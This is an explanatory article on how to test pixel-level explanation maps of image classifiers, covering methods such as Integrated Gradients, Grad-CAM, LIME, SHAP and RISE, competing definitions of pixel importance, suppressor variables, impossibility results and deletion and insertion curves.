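# How to Test Pixel-Level Explanations of Image Classifiers

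## Explanation maps and why they are hard to check

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and gives a score to each class on a fixed list, such as the thousand object categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Most are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from millions of numbers adjusted during training, not from rules a programmer wrote. An explanation map is meant to show which parts of the picture produced one of the scores. It gives each pixel or patch a number for its importance to that score, and people usually view the numbers as a heatmap over the image. Papers also call it a saliency, attribution or relevance map.

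Explanation maps are appealing because they can suggest why a classifier made a mistake. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) asked why ResNet50, a widely used network, found a cow in a photograph of sheep. Their map for "cow" highlighted the black sheep, and they suggested that the training photographs contained few black sheep. The map alone can't show whether this explanation is right.

### What the classifier outputs

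The last layer of a classifier produces one raw number per class, the logit. A function named softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. If $S_c$ is the logit of class $c$, its probability is

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

where the sum runs over all the classes. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Lower the second logit from 1 to 0 and the first class rises to 0.79, although its own logit has not moved. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, preferred logits for this reason when they generated images typical of a class: a procedure that chases a high probability can get there by suppressing the other classes. Their explanation maps use the logit too.

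*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses a photograph of a dog and a cat as an example. The network VGG-16 gave "boxer" a probability of 0.40 and "tiger cat" a smaller one. The map for "boxer" covers the dog and the map for "tiger cat" covers the cat, so the same photograph has a different map for each class.

They then altered the photograph, too slightly for a person to notice, until the network gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. "Boxer" fell to about $10^{-20}$, yet the maps for the two animals still highlighted the animals. Selvaraju and colleagues took this as a sign of robustness. But the "boxer" map looks much the same at 0.40 and at practically zero, so it shows little about the strength of the evidence. Softmax explains part of the drop, because a higher "airliner" logit lowers every other probability. It can't explain all of it, because "boxer" went from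 ahead of "tiger cat" to behind it by a factor of about 6,000, so at least one of the two animal logits must have changed as well.

### How explanation methods make a map

The simplest explanation method is the plain gradient. Simonyan and colleagues differentiated the class logit with respect to every pixel value and scored each pixel's importance by its largest absolute derivative across the three colour channels. A high score means that the logit is sensitive to small changes in that pixel. Computing the whole map takes one backward pass through the network.

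Tiny changes can mislead, though. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a network with one input whose output climbs from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit, even though it is the only reason that the output is 1. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, compares the image $x$ with a reference image $x'$ that stands for "nothing there", normally a black one:

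$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the class score and $i$ is the index of a pixel value. In practice the program fades from the reference image to the real one in 20 to 300 steps, averages the gradients along the way and multiplies by the difference in pixel value. The scores then add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. Because of the factor at the front, a black pixel always scores zero when the reference image is black, as *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) points out. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a black ball on a white background, which would stay dark on any map multiplied by pixel values even if the classifier recognised it correctly.

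SmoothGrad is meant to reduce the noise in gradient maps, which tend to look like static. Smilkov and colleagues found that the gradient at a single pixel can change sharply between two images that look identical to a person. Their method makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each and averages the copies' gradient maps. A squared variant squares each map before averaging, so that positive and negative values cannot cancel. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, note that the squared variant is the default in the released code, although the original publication does not describe it. A related method, VarGrad, takes the variance of the noisy copies' maps instead of their mean.

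Grad-CAM works further inside the network. A convolutional network passes the image through layers of small filters, and each filter produces a feature map, a coarse grid that records where the filter's pattern occurred. Grad-CAM weights each feature map of the last convolutional layer by the average gradient of the class logit over that map, adds the weighted maps together and sets negative values to zero. In VGG-16 the result is a 14 by 14 grid stretched over the image. For an input of 224 by 224 pixels, each cell covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels, so the explanation is coarser than the term "pixel-level" suggests.

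Other methods edit the image without examining or changing the network's internals. The most direct is occlusion, which Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. They covered portions of the image and observed how the output changed. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which divides the image into superpixels (connected patches of similar pixels), greys out random subsets of them and records the class probability each time. It then fits a linear model to these results, giving more weight to versions close to the original, and uses the model's coefficients as the importance scores.

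SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, also gives each part of the input one number. It builds on the Shapley value from game theory, which is the average change in the output when a part is switched on, taken over every possible order of switching on the parts one at a time. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 parts and so 10,000! possible orders, so practical versions approximate this average.

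RISE, the method behind the sheep example, multiplies the image by each of thousands of random masks that dim some areas and keep others. A pixel's importance is the average class score over the masks that kept it. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) ignores the masks' soft edges and writes the importance of pixel $i$ as $a_i = \mathbb{E}[f(x \odot m) \mid m_i = 1]$, where $m$ is a mask of ones and zeros, $\odot$ multiplies it with the image $x$ pixel by pixel, and $f$ is the classifier's score for the class.

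A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and turns each patch into a token, a vector that the network processes as a language model processes a word (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020, *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*). An image of height $H$ and width $W$ with patches of side $P$ gives $HW/P^2$ tokens, which is 196 for a 224-pixel square image and 16-pixel patches. The network adds a class token, which belongs to no patch, and classifies the image from that token's final state. In every layer, the tokens draw information from one another with adjustable weights, called attention. An attention map shows how heavily the class token draws on each patch, usually in the last layer.

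Sundararajan and colleagues warned against treating the attention weights that a recurrent network already computes as an explanation of its output, because information also reaches the output by routes that the weights don't cover.

### Why looking at the map does not settle it

An ordinary prediction can be checked against a label, such as "boxer", that somebody gave the photograph after looking at it. No such label exists for the pixels that a classifier relied on. As Hooker and colleagues point out, if we knew what mattered to the model, we would not need to estimate it. Anyone with the files can read all 86 million parameters of the smallest vision transformer that Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe. But a complete record of the network's arithmetic does not show which pixels mattered most, and people want a map because that record is too long to follow.

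Many papers have judged explanation maps by eye. Smilkov and colleagues show a gradient map for a photograph of a gazelle and concede that the bright pixels scattered across it might faithfully describe what the network does. Lacking any ground truth, they judged maps by visual coherence, such as whether the highlights fell on the object and not on the background. This criterion presumes that the classifier attends to the object, but a map is supposed to show whether it does. They also chose the noise level of SmoothGrad, 10 to 20 per cent, by how the maps looked. A map's appearance also depends on the colour scale. A few extreme values can leave almost the whole map black unless they are capped, so the same scores can look clear or unreadable.

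*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical classifier trained to detect tumours in X-rays, where every training image with a tumour happens to carry a small cross at the bottom. The classifier learns to detect the cross, because that is enough to identify the training images with tumours. If the cross sits in a corner, the correct explanation map has one bright spot there and nothing over the body. A doctor would call this a bad map and would probably prefer one that highlights the suspicious tissue, although that map hides the fact that the classifier will fail on X-rays from a hospital that prints no crosses.

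Even a more suspicious doctor would struggle to interpret the map. A bright corner could mean that the classifier uses the cross or that the explanation method has malfunctioned, and the map looks the same either way. Sundararajan and colleagues found a more general version of this problem. Every empirical check they could think of could not separate faults of the classifier, faults of the explanation method and side effects of editing the image. They turned instead to axioms, which are properties that any sensible method ought to have. Axioms exclude some bad methods, but Integrated Gradients satisfies theirs and still cannot highlight a black ball.

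In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. The corner map is faithful but implausible. They argue against grading faithfulness by eye because a person who understood the model well enough to grade the explanation would not need it. Their subject was language models, but the argument also applies to images. They consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation to be possibly the worst case, and give the example of a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending and believes the reasons shown with it.

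Maps can still suggest useful hypotheses. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 images of each from a search engine, and it reached only 82 per cent accuracy on test images. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. The team then counted and found that 78 per cent of the doctors were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women. After they balanced the training set, accuracy rose to 90 per cent on a more balanced test set. The counting and retraining supported the hypothesis that the maps had suggested, although balanced data would probably have helped whatever the maps had shown.

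Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any explanation short of the full model loses information, so a determined critic can always find an input where it fails. They argue that the useful question is whether a method is faithful enough for a given purpose. A map cannot show the basis for some decisions at all. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tint covers the whole image, so no choice of superpixels can express it.

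### The parts of a test

Visual inspection is not enough to check an explanation map, so measurement is needed. In an early example, Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of 2,510 images, recorded how much the classifier's score changed, and checked whether Grad-CAM gave high values to the patches that changed the score most. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated, averaged 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values as it works back through the network. They concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful. The ranking may well be right, but both correlations are low, and occlusion, the method used to test the maps, is itself an explanation method.

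Every test of this kind contains a definition of importance. In the Grad-CAM test, a patch matters if covering it changes the score. Other definitions give different answers, even for a simple function. Sundararajan and colleagues consider $\min(x_1, x_2)$, the smaller of two inputs, as the inputs move from a reference of (0, 0) to (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while the Shapley value splits it equally. They admit that preferring either result seems somewhat subjective.

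A test also needs a way to remove pixels, which means replacing their original content with a fill. The fill can be a constant colour, blur, noise, values from neighbouring pixels or content from a generative model. Some fill is always needed because an image file cannot mark a pixel as absent, and the resulting image may be unlike anything in the training data. The fill is part of the test, whereas the reference image is part of the explanation method, although both are often plain black. Occlusion, LIME and RISE use removal to make their maps, which could give them an advantage in a test that removes pixels the same way.

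Then either the original classifier or a new one trained on edited images has to score the edited images. Finally, the experimenter summarizes the scores in one number, such as a rank correlation or the area under a deletion curve, which tracks the class score as the experimenter removes pixels in the order the map gives.

That number means little without a baseline. Hooker and colleagues used two control maps computed without the classifier: random scores, and a Sobel filter, which marks the edges in a picture. An explanation method ought to beat both. The Sobel filter is the more demanding control because it traces the outlines of objects, so its map can look like a plausible explanation. Random scores would average about zero on the rank correlation used by Selvaraju and colleagues, who gave no figure for an edge filter.

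## What "important pixel" should mean

Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if a photograph shows at least one cat's eye and 0 otherwise. A photograph has one eye in patch A and one in patch B. How important is patch A?

If we blank out only A, the output stays at 1 because B is still visible, and blanking out only B doesn't change it either. A test that removes one patch at a time would give both eyes a score of 0, the same as the carpet. But if the test starts from an empty image and restores only A, the output jumps from 0 to 1, and A gets the maximum score. Both results are correct, because the two tests measure different quantities.

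The Shapley value lands between the two. To compute it for an image, *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026) treats the pixels as players in a cooperative game. The value $v(T)$ of a set $T$ is the class score when only the members of $T$ keep their content and a fixed fill replaces the rest. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, write the Shapley value of player $i$ as

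$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{M!}\sum_R \left[v(T^R \cup \{i\}) - v(T^R)\right]$$

where $M$ is the number of players, $R$ runs over all the orders in which they can join, and $T^R$ is the set that joined before $i$. Two patches have two possible orders. If A joins first, it raises the output from 0 to 1 and contributes 1. If B joins first, A contributes 0. The average is 0.5, and by symmetry B also gets 0.5.

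The two scores add up to the total change of 1, which is a fair way to divide credit. But no removal or restoration of patches in this photograph changes the output by 0.5. The Shapley value also hides a difference that the simpler tests reveal. Take a stricter classifier that outputs 1 only if both eyes are visible:

| Quantity | Either eye is enough | Both eyes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Drop when A alone is missing | 0 | 1 |
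| Rise when A alone is restored | 1 | 0 |
| Drop when both eyes are missing | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of A | 0.5 | 0.5 |

No pair of additive scores can describe the either-eye classifier, because A, B and the pair should each score 1, but the scores for A and B would add up to 2. *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (2024) adds an interaction score, which is the credit of the pair treated as one player minus the credits A and B would each earn with the other absent. This score is −1 for the either-eye classifier, which indicates redundancy, and +1 for the strict one. An ordinary heatmap can't show the interaction because it scores each patch separately.

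### Enough, or needed

Covert and Lee (2022), in *Evaluating XAI*, a university lecture, use terms from logic for these two quantities. They call a set of features sufficient if the class probability is close to 1 when only that set is known, and necessary if the probability is close to 0 when everything except that set is known. For the either-eye classifier, A and B are each sufficient, but only the pair is necessary. Covert and Lee suggest that the truly important features should pass both tests, which here means both eyes together. A map that highlighted only one eye would fail the necessity test, even though that eye is enough for a "cat" verdict.

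*Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) shows that the Shapley value can be read as the average amount by which a feature increases the sufficiency of a random set of features. It recommends reporting the sufficient and necessary sets themselves, because they are more transparent than an average.

Kelly and Chockler (2025) search for such sets in real networks in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*. They call a set of pixels sufficient if the network still predicts the same class when a fill replaces all the other pixels, and if no smaller set within it would do the same. ResNet50 labels one of their photographs "ladybug" with a confidence of 0.46. A small group of its pixels was enough for that label, but restoring at most 20 more changed the label to "adolescent newt". Restoring the whole photograph changed it back to "ladybug".

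So keeping more of the original picture can reduce support for the original class, and a set of pixels that is sufficient against one background may not be sufficient against another. Sufficiency also depends on whether the pixels only have to produce the original label or also have to match the original confidence. In another photograph, of a washbasin, Kelly and Chockler found that a very small set of pixels produced the label with a confidence of only 0.04, compared with 0.6 for the full image. A larger set, both sufficient and necessary, reached about 0.76. To match the original 0.6, they had to keep 82 per cent of the image, because some of the remaining pixels lowered the confidence.

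The unit of removal matters as much. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, define the importance of a component $C_j$ as

$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus C_j)$$

where $x \setminus C_j$ is the image after an edit removes that component. If the component is one eye, the formula gives 0. If it is the pair of eyes, the formula gives 1. The experimenter decides what counts as a component, and an image has far too many groups of pixels for anyone to try them all.

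### Which output, and for which class

The cat's-eye classifier has a single output, whereas an ordinary classifier has one per class. Simonyan and colleagues used logits for their maps. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, score their tests with probabilities, because these are bounded and closer to what the classifier reports. The choice can reverse the sign of a pixel's importance. Differentiating the softmax formula gives

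$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial x_i} = P_c\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i} - \sum_k P_k \frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

and *ECSEL* (2026) derives the same relation for proportional changes in a feature. A pixel raises the probability of a class only if it raises that class's logit by more than the probability-weighted average over all the classes.

Suppose the logits for "tabby", "Egyptian cat" and "dog" are 2, 1 and 0, so that "tabby" has a probability of 0.67. Restoring a patch of fur adds 1 to the "tabby" logit and 3 to the "Egyptian cat" logit, so the probability of "tabby" drops to 0.27 even though its logit rises. A map of the logit would mark the fur as evidence for "tabby", while a map of the probability would mark it as evidence against.

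Logits have another weakness. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, but *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026) shows that it can change a single logit's map considerably. For example, if a network raised every logit by the same amount whenever the sky was bright, it would produce maps that highlight the sky even though the sky had no effect on its predictions. The proposed remedy is to explain the difference between two logits, which cancels the shared amount. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that maps for logits and for probabilities grow more alike as the number of classes increases, so the gap may be small in practice for large label sets.

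A map that explains one class has a different purpose from a map that explains the difference between two. Elisha and colleagues sort explanations by whether they contrast classes ("why husky and not shih-tzu?" rather than "why husky?") and by whether they concern a single class or a group ("why dog?"). Blue eyes and a distinctive coat might explain "husky", while general dog features explain "dog". Deletion and insertion curves normally track one class's probability, so they can't show whether a map highlights the pixels that distinguish a husky from a shih-tzu. Elisha and colleagues therefore remove the highlighted pixels in steps of 10 per cent and track the gap between the two classes' probabilities.

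Some evidence suggests that the distinction matters. *Explaining Probabilistic Models with Distributional Values* (2024) compares scores by changing a classifier's input in the order each one gives. Using scores built for a pair of classes lowered the output for one class and raised it for the other. Using ordinary Shapley values for either class alone generally changed the outputs more slowly, or changed only one of them.

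When the classifier is wrong, the tester must also choose between the predicted and the true class. For the sheep that ResNet50 partly took for a cow, the "cow" map might reveal the mistake, while the "sheep" map shows the evidence for the right answer. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, list this among the choices that can affect a removal test. Their classifier, which sorts breast MRI scans into three classes, was right on 57 per cent of the test cases, so for the other 43 per cent the two choices would mean tracking different scores.

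Some maps, such as attention maps, are not specific to any class. Poolpol and colleagues asked whether it is fair to compare them with Grad-CAM's class-specific maps. On the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better, Grad-CAM scored 0.336, last-layer attention 0.407 and a random order 0.512. They then made a class-agnostic Grad-CAM by averaging its maps over the three classes, and this version scored 0.475, worse than attention. Much of Grad-CAM's lead may therefore come from computing its map for the same class that the test tracks. However, the averaged version also used absolute gradients, whereas the original discards negative values, so averaging may not explain the whole difference.

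### Order or size

Suppose one map gives the eyes 0.5 each and the carpet 0, and another gives the eyes 0.02 each and the carpet 0.01. A test that only uses the order of the pixels can't distinguish these maps because, as Covert and Lee point out, it ignores any change to the scores that preserves their ranking. Such a test is reasonable if a user only wants to know where to look first, but it doesn't check the scores themselves.

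Ancona and colleagues proposed a test of the scores called sensitivity-n. It draws many random sets of $n$ features, adds up the scores in each set, and correlates these sums with how much the classifier's output changes when each set is removed. This suits methods such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP, whose scores add up to a change in output. But it also assumes that the features' effects add, which is false for the two eyes. A negative score can mean evidence against the class, and ranking by absolute value puts strongly negative pixels near the top, which affects tests that retrain the classifier.

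When features are correlated, as a cat's two eyes usually are, one training run may produce a network that relies on the left eye, and another may produce an equally accurate network that relies on the right. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features by importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once under such correlation. The proof, which was checked by computer, depends on there being equally good models that rely on different features. A ranking that changes when the network is retrained can still be acceptable to someone studying one particular network, but probably not to someone who wants to learn about cats.

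### Pixels that only cancel noise

So far, a pixel has mattered because it carries evidence about the class. A classifier may also rely on pixels that carry none. Suppose that a cat's eye makes one patch brighter, but so does a lamp that varies from photograph to photograph. A second patch shows only a bare wall under the same lamp. In the notation of Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, the brightnesses are

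$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta$$

where $z$ is 1 for a cat and −1 for no cat, and $\eta$ is the lamplight. The classifier computes $x_1 - x_2$, which equals $z$, and is always right. If $\eta$ is 3 and there is a cat, it subtracts 3 from 4 and gets 1. The wall alone would give no better than a coin toss, yet without it the classifier can't remove the lamplight. Statisticians call a feature like the wall a suppressor variable.

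Wilming and colleagues argue that a map shouldn't mark the wall, because they call a feature important only if it has a statistical association with the class, and the wall has none. The plain gradient breaks this rule because it gives the two patches scores of 1 and −1, which are equal in size. Pixel flipping, a removal test, also breaks it. In their more general version of the example, it assigns importance to the suppressor whenever the noise in the two features is correlated. A method that scores each feature by its covariance with the classifier's output gives the wall zero. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) extends that idea to non-linear models.

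Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, add Shapley values, LIME and Integrated Gradients to the methods that credit suppressors. They object that removal tests then give these methods better scores for crediting suppressors, because the classifier does get worse when the wall is removed. They suggest that lighting, weather or an object in front of the target could be suppressors in photographs. *Feature salience* (2026) gives the example of a watermark printed over an object, where a good classifier might read the watermark in order to subtract it.

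The opposing view is that a map should report whatever the model uses. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues define the correct explanation this way, even if the model relies on undesirable correlations. Chen and colleagues think being "true to the model" is best for most uses of explanations. They tested this on loan applications by letting hypothetical applicants change up to ten features, one at a time, in the order of their Shapley values. The predicted risk of default fell far more when the Shapley values credited only the features the model uses than when they spread credit over correlated features. But spreading credit worked better for finding the 40 genes, out of 1,000, that drove a simulated drug response.

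Spreading credit doesn't solve the problem of suppressors, though. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives an example in which blood glucose is 85, plus 0.4 times the carbohydrate in the patient's breakfast, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. Without noise, a reading of 125 fits either a healthy patient who ate 100 units of carbohydrate or a diabetic who ate nothing. For a given reading, a big breakfast is therefore evidence against diabetes, so Shapley values based on the data give breakfast a negative score. A reader could easily conclude that breakfast protects against diabetes. The paper's corrected version gives breakfast no importance, but it needs a diagram of what causes what, and hardly anyone has one for the pixels of ordinary photographs.

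The association rule can also miss features that matter. Martin and Haufe concede that looking at features one at a time is not enough, because two features can carry information together that neither carries alone. If two independent lamps are each lit half the time, and the class is 1 when exactly one is lit and 0 otherwise, neither lamp alone is associated with the class, but together they determine it.

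Much of the dispute is about what it means to change the wall. Turning up the lamp in the room brightens both patches and leaves $x_1 - x_2$ the same, but painting over the wall patch in the image file changes the output. Removal tests edit files, so they measure the effect of changing pixels directly. Under Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness, a map of this classifier has to include the wall, but the map misleads a reader who takes the wall as evidence of a cat. The same problem arises in Haufe and colleagues' example of a hiring model that gives weight to a protected attribute such as sex. The model may be exploiting the attribute or removing its influence from other inputs, and the importance score alone doesn't show which.

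### What some maps cannot tell

A score may not answer the question a user has in mind, even when the output and the meaning of importance are fixed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves this for methods that are complete and linear, a large family that includes Integrated Gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output for the image and the (average) output for the reference. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

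The questions are whether the model's output changes when a pixel in the image gets slightly brighter and, if so, whether it rises or falls. A user who answers from the pixel's score has one chance of being right when the output rises and another when it falls. If the user guesses by flipping a coin, fair or biased, the two chances add up to 1. By the theorem, no rule for reading a complete and linear map can guarantee a higher sum.

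A one-pixel example shows why. Suppose the pixel's brightness is 0.8 and the reference brightness is 0. One model outputs 0 at brightness 0, 0.4 at 0.7, 0.5 at 0.8 and 0.6 at 0.9, with straight lines between. A second model outputs 0, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 at the same points. Completeness forces a score of $0.5 - 0 = 0.5$ for both, but near 0.8, brightening the pixel raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. Linearity extends the example to images with many pixels, because a model can depend on just one of them. Bilodeau and colleagues show that any local behaviour can occur with any score.

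The proof rests on two assumptions. First, the pixel must be able to vary around its current value, and the reference must lie at least partly outside that range. A black reference usually meets this condition. Second, the set of possible models must include functions that behave as required near the image and change elsewhere to produce the chosen score. ReLU networks, whose units pass positive values and turn negative ones into zero, can represent such functions.

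This worst-case result applies only to methods that are both complete and linear, although *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. The plain gradient answers the question about sensitivity correctly if the change is small enough, and most methods succeed on linear models. The theorem also doesn't show that an ordinarily trained network is one of the bad cases, only that the map can't rule this out.

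Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on three collections of small images: handwritten digits, clothing and the ten everyday categories of CIFAR-10. For each collection, they trained ten networks, took 20 test images and tested ten randomly chosen pixels, varying each by up to 10 per cent of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance, and so did the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME. This is worrying for anyone who reads maps pixel by pixel. It is weaker evidence about whole patches, because a small change to one pixel often has almost no effect on an image classifier. With even smaller changes, the researchers found cases where the output did not change at all.

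### Choosing the question first

Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that a user should state the task first and then, where possible, query the model directly. For example, the user could ask whether changing a ten-pixel watermark by 5 per cent can move the output by more than 1 per cent. If the output can't change faster than the input, about 20,000 runs of the model are enough to detect such sensitivity more than 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, and a real network's output may change much faster than its input. Still, the user gets an answer with a known error rate, which a heatmap doesn't provide. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) instead drops completeness as too restrictive but keeps linearity.

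For people who still want a map, Sarpong and Commey list five choices that can determine what its numbers mean: how the method represents a missing feature, which reference it compares with, the path it follows from the reference to the image, which edited images it samples, and what quantity it passes back through the network. They want authors to report these choices with every map, and they offer a ten-item checklist. For Shapley values, how the method represents missing features often matters most. A fixed fill can produce different scores from a fill sampled to fit the visible pixels. Inpainting raises the same problem.

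Readers can't tell from a list of settings whether the map suits its purpose. Haufe and colleagues want developers to identify what the user needs to know and turn that into a formal requirement before designing a method. A developer who wants to discard unused inputs needs to know every feature the model uses, including suppressors. A doctor who worries about a confounded scan needs to know whether a feature is really connected with the disease, which can't be determined from the model alone. Covert and Lee take a milder view, writing that "no method is wrong, but some are misaligned with user questions". They treat a metric as a formal version of a user's question. For the two-eyed cat, testing whether the model would still predict "cat" with one eye covered requires removing one eye, while finding what must be hidden to change the prediction requires removing both.

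## Deletion and insertion curves

Most published comparisons of explanation maps use a removal test that depends only on how a map ranks the pixels. The tester removes patches of the image one at a time, starting with those that have the highest scores in the map, and records the class score after each removal. The area under the resulting curve summarizes the test in one number.

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a cat a score of 0.9, and the photograph has four patches: the cat's face, its body, some grass and the sky. Map A ranks them in that order. Map B puts the sky first, then the body, the face and the grass. The score for "cat" might fall like this:

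| Patches removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Map B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

If $s_k$ is the score after $k$ of $n$ steps, the trapezoid rule gives the area as

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{s_{k-1}+s_k}{2}$$

which is 0.30 for map A and 0.50 for map B. Lower is better, because a small area means that the score fell early. Both curves run from 0.9 to 0.1, since every order starts with the whole image and ends with an empty one. The difference in area comes entirely from the ranking.

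### From flipped digits to photographs

The test grew out of a simpler one by Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015). Their paper, *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced LRP, which passes the class score back through the network, dividing it among the neurons of each layer until it reaches the pixels. They checked LRP's maps on handwritten digits whose pixels ranged from −1 for white to 1 for black, and "flipped" pixels by multiplying them by −1. On about 2,000 threes and fours, the classifier's score for the right digit fell quickly when they started with the pixels LRP scored highest, but slowly when they started with those scored closest to zero.

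But flipping a pixel can add evidence as well as remove it. Flipping the highest-scored pixels of a three turned it into an eight, because some of the evidence for a three was white space, which flipping made black. Part of the fall in the score may therefore have come from new evidence for another digit.

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the test to photographs. They divided each one into regions of 9 by 9 pixels and removed them in the map's order:

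$$x^{(0)} = x, \qquad x^{(k)} = g(x^{(k-1)}, r_k)$$

Here $r_k$ is the region with the $k$-th highest score, and $g$ fills it with random values. They averaged the fall in the score over the steps and over all the images, and called the result the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right\rangle$$

$L$ is the number of removals, and the angle brackets mean the average over the images. For the cat photograph, the AOPC is 0.56 for map A and 0.40 for map B. Higher is better because the area lies above the curve. On all three collections of photographs that Samek and colleagues tried, LRP had a higher AOPC than gradient maps and an older method called deconvolution. The same researchers had developed LRP, although they point out that the test does not use the principle behind LRP.

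Petsiuk and colleagues gave the test its usual form when they introduced RISE. Their deletion curve tracks the class probability as pixels disappear from the image, and their insertion curve tracks it as pixels return to an empty one. In the notation of Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, the edited images are

$$x_{\mathrm{del}}^{(k)} = x \odot (1-M_k) + x_0 \odot M_k, \qquad x_{\mathrm{ins}}^{(k)} = x \odot M_k + x_0 \odot (1-M_k)$$

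where the mask $M_k$ is 1 at the $k$ highest-scored pixels and 0 elsewhere, and $x_0$ supplies the fill. A good map has a small deletion area and a large insertion area. Petsiuk and colleagues used black as the fill for deletion and a blurred copy of the image for insertion, and the choice of fill has large effects of its own.

Researchers still routinely use the areas under both curves. Schinagl and colleagues report them for eight existing explanation methods on two vision transformers, using all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They also train a network to produce maps that optimize these areas.

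### Settings that change the result

Even with a single fixed fill, a tester has to make several choices that can change which map wins.

If deletion and insertion use the same fill, an insertion curve is a deletion curve that removes the least relevant pixels first, read backwards. For example, restoring the ten highest-scored pixels to an image that is all fill produces the same picture as deleting every other pixel from the original. The two curves therefore have the same area under them.

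Deletion and insertion test different things. Suppose the classifier that needs only one cat's eye is given a photograph with two eye patches, a carpet patch and a wall patch. One map ranks both eyes first, while another ranks one eye first and the other last. Their deletion areas are 0.375 and 0.875, so the first map scores much better. Their insertion areas are both 0.875, because restoring one eye brings the output back to 1. For a classifier that needs both eyes, the deletion area is 0.125 for both maps, and only insertion separates them, with areas of 0.625 and 0.125.

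The two removal orders also rank methods differently on real networks. In *What Helps—and What Hurts*, Su and Luo (2026) removed the 196 patches of a vision transformer's input one by one in both orders. On ImageNet, an existing method, AG-CAM, did better than their own method, BiCAM, when the most relevant patches were removed first (an area of 0.161 against 0.165, where lower is better), but BiCAM did better when the least relevant were removed first (0.548 against 0.530, where higher is better). Su and Luo score each method by the gap between its two areas, which puts BiCAM ahead by 0.382 to 0.369 but hides the difference in ranking.

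Some researchers prefer deletion. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) notes that the first few steps largely determine the area under each curve. In deletion, these steps stay close to the original image, whereas in insertion they stay close to an empty one, where the classifier's behaviour is less relevant to the photograph. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) makes the same argument and also reports that making maps on finer grids improved the deletion area, while coarser grids improved the insertion area. It suggests that a spread-out map restores more secondary information early on. Changing only a method's resolution could therefore raise its rank on one measure and lower it on the other.

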